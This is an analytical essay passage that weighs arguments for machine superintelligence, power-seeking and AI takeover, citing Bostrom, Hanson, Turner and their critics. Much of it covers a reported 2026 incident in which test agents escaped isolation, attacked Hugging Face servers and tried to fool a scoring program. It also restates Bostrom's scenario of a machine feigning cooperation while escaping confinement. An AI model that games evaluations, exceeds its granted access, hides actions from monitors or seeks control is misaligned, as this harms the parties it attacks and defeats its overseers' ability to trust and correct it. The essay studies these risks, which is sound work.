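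This is the best case for step 4 as applied to emulation, but it assumes that researchers with human-level intelligence can find an extendible method given enough time. Emulations would only help them find it sooner, and the machine that surpassed people would probably not be a copied brain.

### Diminishing returns

A machine slightly more intelligent than any person might not be much of a threat. Chalmers argues that it could lead to superintelligence, using Good's idea that each machine designs a better one. His key assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion.

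Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last. After 49 generations, the newest machine would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. But suppose the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, which is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail. Then no machine, however many generations passed, would ever be more than about 21% better than the first. (Both sums assume that intelligence is something people can measure on such a scale.)

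Chalmers supports the thesis by saying that a fairly small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that one example from the early days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, doesn't show whether progress would continue through many generations. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

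Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved over 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Clancy reviews this debate in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* and finds considerable agreement about what the data show. The explanation is more controversial, as the title of Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests.

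These figures may weaken the argument less than they seem to, because the researchers were human and could not run on the chips they improved. Chalmers quotes a simple version of the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which the researchers do run on the computers they improve, and each doubling of speed takes them two subjective years of work. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the researchers are now twice as fast, the third takes six months, and the infinite series takes four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, but the example shows how the process would accelerate.

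Bloom's 18-fold increase in effort over the 21 or so doublings between 1971 and 2014 means that each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before. If each doubling also made the researchers twice as fast, the next would take 57% as long. Diminishing returns of this size would therefore lengthen the whole series only from four years to about four years and eight months.

A bigger problem is that the sum leaves out material constraints. Even a very fast emulation can't build a chip factory just by thinking, and Thorstad points out that mining, construction and power generation all take time. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the rest can't be accelerated, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Transistors also face physical limits, since the best are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

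Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But this depends partly on the scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points about a hundred to one, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Chalmers warns that a change of scale can make the argument for an intelligence explosion succeed or fail, so what matters is what a machine could do.

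Thorstad grants that engineers might improve the first brain emulation quickly, for instance by simplifying the model so that it runs faster. He sees no reason to expect such gains to continue until they produce superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom also expects diminishing returns. But Thorstad is arguing against the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he allows that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His objections therefore leave room for a machine moderately better than the best people, which may or may not be enough for the later steps of the argument.

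### Is there enough electricity?

The physicist Lawrence Krauss thought energy would be an obstacle long before a machine could outgrow human ability. In *What, Me Worry?*, Krauss (2015) estimated that a computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of the power all of humanity uses. By his figures, a brain uses about 10 watts, so computers would have to become a trillion times more efficient to match it. That is about 40 doublings, or 120 years if efficiency doubles every three years. Krauss saw no other obstacle in principle and expected thinking computers to be designed very differently from current ones.

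Sandberg replied by working out how fast Krauss's computer would be. Computers at the time used an average of about 25 billionths of a joule per operation, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which is more than most estimates for a brain. Sandberg also cited a finding that efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, which would reduce Krauss's 120 years to about 63.

Hardware has improved a great deal since then. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a figure of about a trillion operations per joule for current AI hardware. At that efficiency, the power needed for various estimates of the brain's speed would be:

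| Operations a second | Source of the estimate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Lowest in Zanichelli and colleagues | 1 kilowatt |
| 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | Zanichelli and colleagues, high estimate for fairly simple neurons | 340 kilowatts |
| 10¹⁸ | Median of several estimates that Sandberg cites | 1 megawatt |
| 4 × 10²⁰ | Krauss, as Sandberg reconstructs him | 400 megawatts |
| 10³⁰ | Highest in Zanichelli and colleagues | 1 million terawatts |

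The range in Zanichelli and colleagues is wide because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. The table also assumes that the chips run at full speed, which they rarely do in brain simulations because moving data takes so much time. The LineShine run reached about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes it used.

Actual simulations are a better guide. If each of the 14,012 graphics processors in the Fudan run used a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, which is probably an overestimate, the run used 1.7 billion joules for each simulated second. Running the same model in real time would then take 1.7 gigawatts. Two papers from 2014 gave estimates based on an older IBM simulation. *AHaH Computing* put a real-time model of the human cortex at over 7 gigawatts, and *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex* quoted about 10 gigawatts. These figures are all enormous,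 but none is more than a thousandth of Krauss's estimate.

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a far higher figure from a much more detailed simulation. The Swiss Blue Brain Project used 270 kilowatts to simulate ten million neurons of mouse cortex, and needed more than eight hours for one second of activity. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation would need 2.7 gigawatts to run at about 1/30,000 of real speed, or roughly 80 terawatts to run in real time. Stiefel and Coggan multiply this by three, because they think a superintelligence would have to exceed people by about as much as people exceed chimpanzees. They conclude that outdoing a single brain would take about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. The answer should be about 200 times, because they overstate one ratio by a factor of four. For their main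 estimate, they assume the machine must also outdo all eight billion people combined, which is much more than step 4 requires.

Stiefel and Coggan's simulated human brain would use about 46,000 times as much energy per simulated second as the Fudan model. Much of this gap comes from the difference in detail. Stiefel and Coggan insist that highly simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice", and if they are right, real-time emulation is out of reach on current hardware. But their evidence is that real neurons are complicated, which doesn't show how much of that complexity a copy would need.

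They also claim that any machine as intelligent as a person must do a similar amount of computation. Sandberg gives a good reason to doubt this. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, whereas a person needs about an hour, because people sort with a mental system that evolved for other purposes. A brain-like AI could leave out much of what an emulation would have to copy. We also know from the brain that human-level intelligence is physically possible on very little power. According to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (2026), the brain uses about 20 watts, less than a millionth of what the largest supercomputer uses.

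Energy limits the speed and number of emulations more than it limits achieving the first one. Running one emulation 100 times faster takes about as much power as running 100 copies at normal speed. Each copy of a model like Fudan's would need 1.7 gigawatts to run in real time, so the entire generating capacity of the United States would support about 700 copies, or seven at 100 times real speed. If efficiency improved a thousandfold, which would take about 16 years at Sandberg's rate and 30 at Krauss's, the same power would support about 700,000 copies in real time, or 7,000 at 100 times that speed.

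## Would it want resources or control?

Several scientists who expect machines to become very intelligent still reject step 5. They think people want power because of how they evolved, and that a machine would want it only if somebody built that desire in. Defenders of step 5 reply that a machine could seek power without any such desire, because power would help it achieve whatever goals it had.

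### Intelligence without ambition

Jeff Hawkins, a computer engineer turned neuroscientist, bases his objection on anatomy. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he describes the neocortex, the outer sheet that makes up about three-quarters of the human brain, as machinery for learning a model of the world. People use this model to predict how a water bottle will feel or to plan how to explain an idea. Other parts of the brain are heavily involved in emotions and in traits such as greed. In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins compares the model to a map, which has no aims. The same map can help a general plan an attack or a trader find customers.

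Hawkins therefore wants engineers to copy the neocortex and leave out the "old brain", which controls hunger, fear and sex. *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blog post about his conversation with the writer Sam Harris, quotes him as saying that people could put bad things into computers, just as they could make bad cars, "but we don't do that". The blogger finds this too trusting, because it depends on every builder having the same good sense. People have in fact made many bad cars, mostly unintentionally.

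The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun give an evolutionary version of the objection in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which leaves the goal open. In other clever animals, intelligence often doesn't go with social dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. People tend to assume that the two go together because our ancestors were often violent primates whose intelligence helped them win dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems have not been through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

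The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goals come from elsewhere. He adds that a machine clever enough to take over the world would hardly be stupid enough to misunderstand its makers' instructions. But if goals are separate from intelligence, as he says, a machine might understand exactly what its makers meant and still not have the goal of doing it.

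Bostrom agrees with all these critics that intelligence doesn't produce a wish to rule. His "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If he is right, intelligence doesn't produce kindness or obedience either, so people have to build them in. Zador and LeCun mention Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm people. Writing such a law is much easier than building a machine that follows it, and many of Asimov's stories are about his laws having unexpected results.

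### Motives from a donor or a designer

These objections don't apply to an emulation of a person, which would include the old brain. A copy of the neocortex alone would not behave like the donor and might not do anything at all. People with severe damage to the brainstem's arousal system fall into a coma even if the neocortex is intact. A faithful emulation would therefore have the survival instinct that natural selection gave the donor and that Zador and LeCun say machines lack.

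An emulation would also have the donor's conscience, and the makers could choose someone with a long record of decency. But its situation might give even a modest person reasons to want more control. Its owners could pause, edit or delete it, so it might want to control the computers it ran on for its own safety. The donor's record would be an imperfect guide to how the emulation would respond, because nobody has lived in such circumstances.

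Copying would make a bad choice of donor more serious. If one person in a hundred would try to seize power given a good opportunity, a random group of 1,000 people would contain about ten who would try, and the other 990 could resist. A thousand copies of one donor would all start with the same character, so probably nearly all or nearly none of them would try. Defenders of step 5 can easily argue that an emulation might seek control, but to show that it would, they would need to know who the donor was and how people treated the copy.

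A brain-like AI's motives depend on its builders. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, accepts much of Hawkins's account of brain anatomy but is far more worried than Hawkins about AI. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into a large part that learns, which includes the neocortex, and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that steers the learning with rewards and other inborn signals.

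Byrnes argues that a machine without a steering part would be useless. Thinking involves choosing which idea to pursue and when to give it up, and a system with no preferences would have no reason to pick a promising idea over a silly one. A machine that could invent things would need to want something, at least in the sense of favouring some results and planning to bring them about. Hawkins also accepts that builders would have to give a useful machine goals, so he and Byrnes mainly disagree about how hard it is to choose safe ones.

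Byrnes's most worrying point is that the steering part of the human brain also produces compassion, guilt and the wish for other people's approval. Builders who replaced it with a simple reward, for example for making money, would remove envy and the fear of death, but also the feelings that stop most people from cheating and hurting one another. Nobody yet knows how those feelings work in enough detail to build them into a machine. A machine that acts on its own needs more than Hawkins's map, which is harmless because it doesn't do anything.

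### Power as a means to other goals

The builders might choose a goal that sounds harmless. In a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. Suppose this means winning as many games as possible. The robot will win no more games if somebody switches it off, and it will stop winning at chess if its makers change its goal to winning at draughts. If it gets more computers, it will play better. It therefore has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or changing its goal, and a reason to acquire computers, even though it doesn't fear death or wish to rule anybody.

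A machine that wanted to prove theorems or cure a disease would have much the same reasons to seek resources or control. The tendency of different goals to call for the same means is known as instrumental convergence, and Bostrom's list of these means also includes self-improvement.

In the online debate that followed Zador and LeCun's article, Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave an even simpler example. A robot wants only to fetch coffee, there is a small chance that a person will switch it off, and it has a button that disables the person. Its best plan includes pressing the button. LeCun replied that only a foolish builder would give a robot such a bare goal. Sensible builders, he said, would add other goals, such as a strong aversion to harming people, and would correct mistakes as they found them. The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots*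 (2019) also quotes him as saying that "we are arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody has the beginnings of a design for autonomous and fairly intelligent AI.

Russell's example shows that a machine could resist people without a survival instinct. LeCun's reply is also correct, because whether the robot should press the button depends on all of its goals. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the claim that power would be useful for a wide range of goals from the claim that superintelligent agents would actually pursue it. People often treat these as one claim. Money is useful for nearly everything people want to do, but few people rob banks, because robbery is risky and most people care about other things as well.

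Some philosophers doubt some of the items on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that a rational agent must protect its goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal is not failing to do what the goal requires, because it no longer has the goal. The argument is most convincing for a machine that changes its own mind. It is less convincing if the machine learns today that people will change its goal tomorrow, because today it still has the old goal, and resisting the change would serve that goal.

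### Three outcomes against one

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). To illustrate the idea, suppose a machine can open a door that leads only to outcome A, or a door that leads to a choice between B, C and D. Its goal is a ranking of the four outcomes. If somebody picks the ranking at random, each outcome is equally likely to come first, so the second door is the better choice in three cases out of four. If the second door led to n outcomes, it would be the better choice in n cases out of n + 1.

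A choice that leaves more outcomes open is usually better for the machine because the outcome it wants most is more likely to be among them, not because it values open options for their own sake. In Pac-Man, being eaten by a ghost leaves the player with one outcome, while staying alive leaves many, so a player with almost any goal should avoid the ghosts. Being switched off likewise leaves only one outcome for a machine that can do nothing more once it is off.

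The theorems apply to Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on the state. Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible goals. Roughly, they show that if one choice leaves open a copy of everything the other leaves open, and more besides, then the best plan for most goals is to take the choice with more options. "Most" means that if you shuffle any goal's rewards among the states in every possible way, the choice with more options will be at least as good in at least half of the shuffles, and in a larger share if it contains several copies of the other choice's options.

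A later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extends the result from perfect planners to other ways of making decisions, as long as changing the goal can change the decision. In an early post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner softened a claim that agents tend to seek states that give them more control over the future, because one of his proofs was partly circular.

Even the later theorems are about large collections of goals. In an online discussion, Elstner agrees that they don't prove that any particular agent is likely to seek power, but points to work by Victoria Krakovna that extends the theorems towards individual trained agents. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges.

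### From open options to domination

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were random. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He finds no similar bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as improving itself or acquiring resources, and concludes that these results give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of a catastrophe.

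A defender of Bostrom can reply that comparing plans one at a time may obscure a pattern. Suppose that resources make a thousand new plans possible, and that every detailed plan is equally likely to be the best one. The best plan will then probably begin with gathering resources, because so many plans do. How much this reply helps depends on how many of a real machine's goals would need extra resources.

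Gallow and Turner both rely on goals that are drawn at random or shuffled, but real machines don't get their goals that way. When Gallow discussed a draft of his paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, he accepted that this was the natural place to object, and asked his critics what other probability distribution over possible goals they would use. That is a fair question for anyone who says power-seeking is likely, because how likely it is depends on which set of goals is considered. Builders try to give machines goals that people approve of, which should make power-seeking rarer than it would be with random goals. But training can also produce goals that nobody chose, and no theorem shows how often this happens.

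Another problem is that the example with the doors assumes both are equally easy to open. Suppose each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, but using the second door subtracts 0.25 from that value, perhaps because people would resist. The second door is then the better choice only about half the time, compared with three times in four without the penalty. If the penalty rises to 0.5, the second door is better only about a quarter of the time. Whether a machine has good reason to seek power therefore depends partly on how easily it could get that power, which is the subject of step 6.

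Keeping options open is also much milder than seeking control of the world. A student who takes a wide range of courses keeps her options open, and she doesn't need to stop anyone else from graduating. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which usually seek some power without trying to destroy all their rivals, in part because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. They are sympathetic to the point that an AI might want power too weakly to seek human extinction. (Wiping people out is more than an AI takeover requires, however, and countries have often conquered weaker neighbours without exterminating them.)

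Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the fear of AI disempowering humanity rests on a strong version of instrumental convergence, which none of the leading defences establishes. He seems right about the theorems. They show that a machine would have a reason to keep its options open, but other reasons may outweigh that one, and the theorems don't show how much power the machine would want.

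How much a machine would want resources or control would depend on its goal. A robot that wanted to fetch one cup of coffee could stop once it had done so, and would gain almost nothing from controlling a country. Omohundro's chess robot is more dangerous, because it wants to win as many games as possible and would always benefit from another computer. Step 5 is therefore most plausible for machines that have goals with no natural limit and little concern for anything else. Only evidence about real systems can show whether builders would make such machines, deliberately or by accident.

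### The attack on Hugging Face

Current AI agents are language models, not copies of any brain. They can use a computer to carry out long tasks without supervision, and companies train them partly by rewarding success. They have no old brain, and they are the best available evidence on whether a machine without human drives would seek power. But the evidence is imperfect, because they learn from a huge amount of human writing and may imitate the motives in it.

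METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive actions or exceeded their users' permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. By the end of July, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

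The most serious known case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these helped attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. The agents gained control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

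Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, gives a different explanation. The agents had already found a way to work out the right answers by cheating, but they had read that the scoring program would also check how they got each answer, so they tried to learn how the scoring worked in order to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

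METR used AI programs to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new recruits. Most agents gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
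| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to understand or gain access to the scoring program, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

The attack counts against the view that only evolution produces a drive to take things. The agents had not evolved and had no hunger or hormones, yet they took access that nobody had offered them in an attempt to pass a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that training was one source of this behaviour. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have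 made the model more likely to act similarly during the tests. Training can therefore do some of what natural selection does in animals, because it strengthens behaviour that has worked, even if nobody wanted it.

However, the agents did not behave as if they had a survival instinct. Some ended their own runs early, or ruined their chances at their tasks, so that the others could learn more about the scoring. One agent with a lot of computing time left hesitated to do this but agreed when others pressed it, reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero. This fits the idea that staying in operation is only a means to an end, and that an agent will give it up when something else seems to matter more.

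It is harder to say whether the agents were seeking power. OpenAI found that some had stopped thinking about their own tasks and begun collecting access, login details and other things that might be useful to the group. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted roughly this behaviour. But instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with very different goals, and these agents all wanted to pass the same test. Most were also copies of one model. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The incident is therefore good evidence that a narrow goal can lead agents to seize resources, but weak evidence that most goals would.

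METR's findings don't suggest that the agents wanted lasting control over anyone. When the agents tried to hide what they were doing, it was mostly from the scoring program and automatic security checks, and they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But METR had to rely on AI programs to read most of the records, and it did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

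Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One vetoed another's plan to email a real person for access to some data because it considered this manipulative. Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

The tests were also unusual in ways that made trouble more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were probably impossible, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses for its public products. When it later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This supports LeCun's view that builders can restrain a machine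 without redesigning it from scratch. But OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in July, and at that scale even a rare tendency would probably show up.

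## Could it take control of the world's resources?

A program in a data centre owns nothing and has no body. To control the world's main resources, it would need money, computing power, energy, and factories to replace its chips as they wore out. It would also need enough armed force to defeat or deter anyone who tried to switch it off. Until robots could do all the physical work, it would need millions of people to keep running power stations, mines and ports.

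A machine could acquire some resources much faster than others. Money and computing time can be transferred over the internet in seconds, but a chip factory takes years to build, so a machine would have to use existing factories and their staff to act quickly. Cooperation can make up for a shortage of almost any other resource. Hernán Cortés had only several hundred Spaniards when he marched on the Aztec capital in 1519, but many thousands of local allies, who had their own reasons to fight, helped him conquer it.

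Machines could gain control of the world's resources by seizure or by gradual displacement. In a seizure, a machine takes resources quickly and against their holders' will. In gradual displacement, people hand over the resources themselves through ordinary hiring and investment decisions, because machines do the work more cheaply. Armies and security software might stop a seizure, but they would be little use against displacement because it involves no attack.

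### From intelligence to domination

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives the best-known account of how a machine could take control, which he describes in four stages. The machine would need what he calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely.

1. Researchers build a machine that can improve itself with their help.
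2. The machine becomes better than they are at designing AI, and quickly gains any other skills it lacks, such as hacking and persuasion.
3. It prepares in secret. It appears cooperative while it talks or hacks its way out of confinement, and then it gathers money and computers.
4. When it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly, using new weapons or taking over existing weapons and institutions.

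Whether the machine could take control depends largely on how long the second stage takes. If the machine went from human ability to superintelligence within days, Bostrom thinks its rivals would probably have no time to catch up. If this took decades, several projects might reach similar levels, and none of them might gain a decisive lead. A copied brain doesn't fit this account well, because it would be hard to improve and would probably have to get its advantage from running faster and in greater numbers.

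Hanson doubts that any single project could pull so far ahead. In an online debate with Yudkowsky, he imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve one another until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of doing this. Yudkowsky answered that it would need an invention as important as animal or human brains. He thought a machine able to redesign its own thinking would be such an invention.

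Hanson gives a reason for his doubt in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He writes that most innovations are small and come from people who build and use things, not from research laboratories. A machine that worked alone and in secret would miss most of these improvements, while its competitors would benefit from them.

### The limits of thinking

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine Wired, objects more broadly that intelligence can't solve problems by itself. In a 2008 essay, he called the belief that it can "thinkism". Kelly argued that no machine could discover how to prevent ageing just by reading everything scientists have published, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Somebody has to do the experiments, and many experiments on living things take months or years. He accepts that a very intelligent machine would speed up science, but it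 would still have to wait for the cells in its laboratory to grow.

Kelly's criticism is strongest against the idea that a machine could secretly invent new weapons. The machine would need materials, a workshop and tests, and somebody might notice any of these. Defenders of Bostrom can reply that a better scientist needs fewer experiments because it chooses them better, and that a machine with money could pay many laboratories to work at once. The machine might not need to invent anything, since people already know how to steal passwords, bribe officials and build nuclear weapons. But using such methods well takes practice, and a machine that had to stay hidden would have few chances to practise a coup.

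The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect the outside world to slow AI down. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because they had to rearrange their buildings and change how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually too, and most slowly where mistakes could kill people.

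Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A company can limit a capable system's power by giving it only the access that a task requires, monitoring what it does and installing automatic cut-offs. They expect dangerous flaws to show up in minor jobs before anyone trusts the system with important ones.

These measures would make seizing control much harder, but slow adoption limits only the power that people choose to give a machine. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took control of servers that nobody had offered them. A machine might also behave well in minor jobs to get a more important one, as Bostrom's does, so those jobs would be a poor test of it. Narayanan and Kapoor are partly recommending these precautions, not just predicting them, and they will protect people only if companies pay for them and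 keep them in place.

### Chances to stop it

Other critics think people would have plenty of opportunities to prevent a disaster. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. They discuss human extinction, but the same checkpoints would apply to a takeover:

- People can decide not to build a superintelligence.
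- They can keep control of the resources it needs.
- They can stop short of automating the whole economy.
- They can keep it away from weapons of mass destruction.
- They can switch it off if it becomes a threat.

Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, tamper-proof "Doomsday Computer" is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, and would therefore have reason to preserve us, as we do the plants that produce our oxygen. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI were trying to wipe them out, and would turn off the computers. He has since called AI an existential risk, though he worries mainly about people misusing it.

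Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build a superintelligence is the most promising checkpoint. Once it existed, it could make money on financial markets, break into systems and store backups in many places. Power grids and banks might depend on it so heavily that switching it off would cause serious damage. But even the decision to build is an unreliable checkpoint, because developers can't always predict what a new model will be able to do, and competition gives them reasons to play down the danger. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

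This reply is good if the machine is far better than people at nearly everything, but weaker if it is a copied person. If its neurons are modelled fairly simply, one human emulation would take up an estimated 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. Sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take 12 to 24 days. Holding it in memory would then require thousands of today's largest AI chips, so it could hardly hide on strangers' laptops. More compact programs could escape more easily, and these obstacles would gradually disappear as hardware improved.

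The number of checkpoints is also less reassuring than it seems, because they are not independent. The competition that led people to build the machine would also push them to connect it to more systems and automate more of the economy. If the five checkpoints were independent and each had an even chance of stopping a takeover, only about 3% of attempts would get past all of them.

Richards is probably right that a machine would need people to keep working for a long time. However, it would not need to leave them in charge, just as many conquerors have ruled the farmers they depended on.

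### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed account of displacement. He expects emulations, which he calls "ems", to replace people in most jobs once they become cheap enough. Employers would choose ems over people, so the ems wouldn't have to rebel or even want power.

Unlike an ordinary worker, an emulation can be copied. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, gives the example of an emulated contract lawyer who is free to copy herself. She will agree to make a copy if it can earn enough to make its life worth living, and the copy could borrow money for its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. She keeps making copies until competition lowers contract lawyers' pay to the least she will accept. Even if other emulated lawyers refused to make copies on these terms, a large share of all contract lawyers would soon be copies of her.

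Hanson described the result more exactly to Gizmodo. In his account, competition should push an emulation's wage down to about

wage = cost of hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + incentive

where the incentive is whatever extra pay it takes to get at least two productive emulations to compete for the job. Suppose that it costs $2,000 a year to rent the hardware and $1 million to train a lawyer, and that each copy works for one year. With ten copies, each would have to earn $102,000 plus the incentive. With 100,000 copies, the cost of training falls to $10 each, and a wage of little more than $2,010 would be enough. Few human lawyers could live on that.

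The formula also shows why this has not happened yet. A model like the Fudan simulation would need 1.7 gigawatts to run in real time. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity alone would cost about $745 million a year, roughly 15,000 times a $50,000 salary.

Wages might rise before they fall. Hanson's earlier growth model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, assumes that machines at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. This makes the remaining human work more valuable, just as cheap mass-produced cars made car designers' work more valuable. Later, machines do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as the price of computers. Rising wages early on would therefore be poor evidence that people's jobs were safe.

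To see how displacement could change control of the economy, suppose that emulations produce 1% of the world's output, and that their output doubles every month while everyone else's stays the same. If total output starts at 100, the emulations' share after n months is

2ⁿ ÷ (2ⁿ + 99).

After three months the emulations' share is 7.5%, and after six months 39%. It passes half in the seventh month and reaches 98% by the end of the year. The rest of the economy still produces 99, so no one is necessarily poorer. But most new investment would probably go to the emulations, and they could outbid people for land and electricity. Hanson imagines billions of emulations living in the space of one skyscraper and paying rents that few people could afford.

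### Could output really double every month?

Hanson bases his growth rate on history. He estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, and about every 900 years after they began to farm. Since the Industrial Revolution, the world economy has come to double about every 15 years. Farming made growth roughly 250 times faster, and industry made it 60 times faster. Another jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. (Hanson's article gives a week to a month, which is too short for these figures.) The forum post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his later prediction that the economy may double "every few months or faster" after a transition of about ten years.

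Two earlier jumps are not much evidence for a third, so Hanson also offers a mechanism. Factories could make emulated workers much faster than people can raise and educate children. The cost of these workers would fall with the cost of computing, which has been falling for decades. A growing economy would also spend more on improving computers.

Caplan called monthly doubling of the world economy the "single craziest claim" in Hanson's book. In a 2016 post for Econlib, he predicted that it would never double even once a year, because of too many political, technological and social obstacles. He had earlier mentioned zoning rules and shortages of natural resources. Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have made the same objection before farming or industry. He added that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world,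 which would be a strong reason to remove them.

Hanson is right that obstacles can give way, but some are physical, and governments cannot remove them by changing the law. Concrete takes time to set, and mines take time to dig. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* contrasts the supply of computing power, which regularly doubles, with the American railway network, which would be extremely hard to double. If the number of workers grows much faster than the supply of equipment and buildings, each additional worker adds less to output and wages fall. Caplan's bottlenecks could therefore slow economic growth and make wages fall further.

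Nordhaus (2015), in *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth*, looked for signs that computing was about to make growth accelerate sharply, and concluded that no such acceleration was near. He thought the main question was how easily information could replace conventional inputs. His tests are only weak evidence against Hanson, because they used data from an economy in which nobody could copy a worker.

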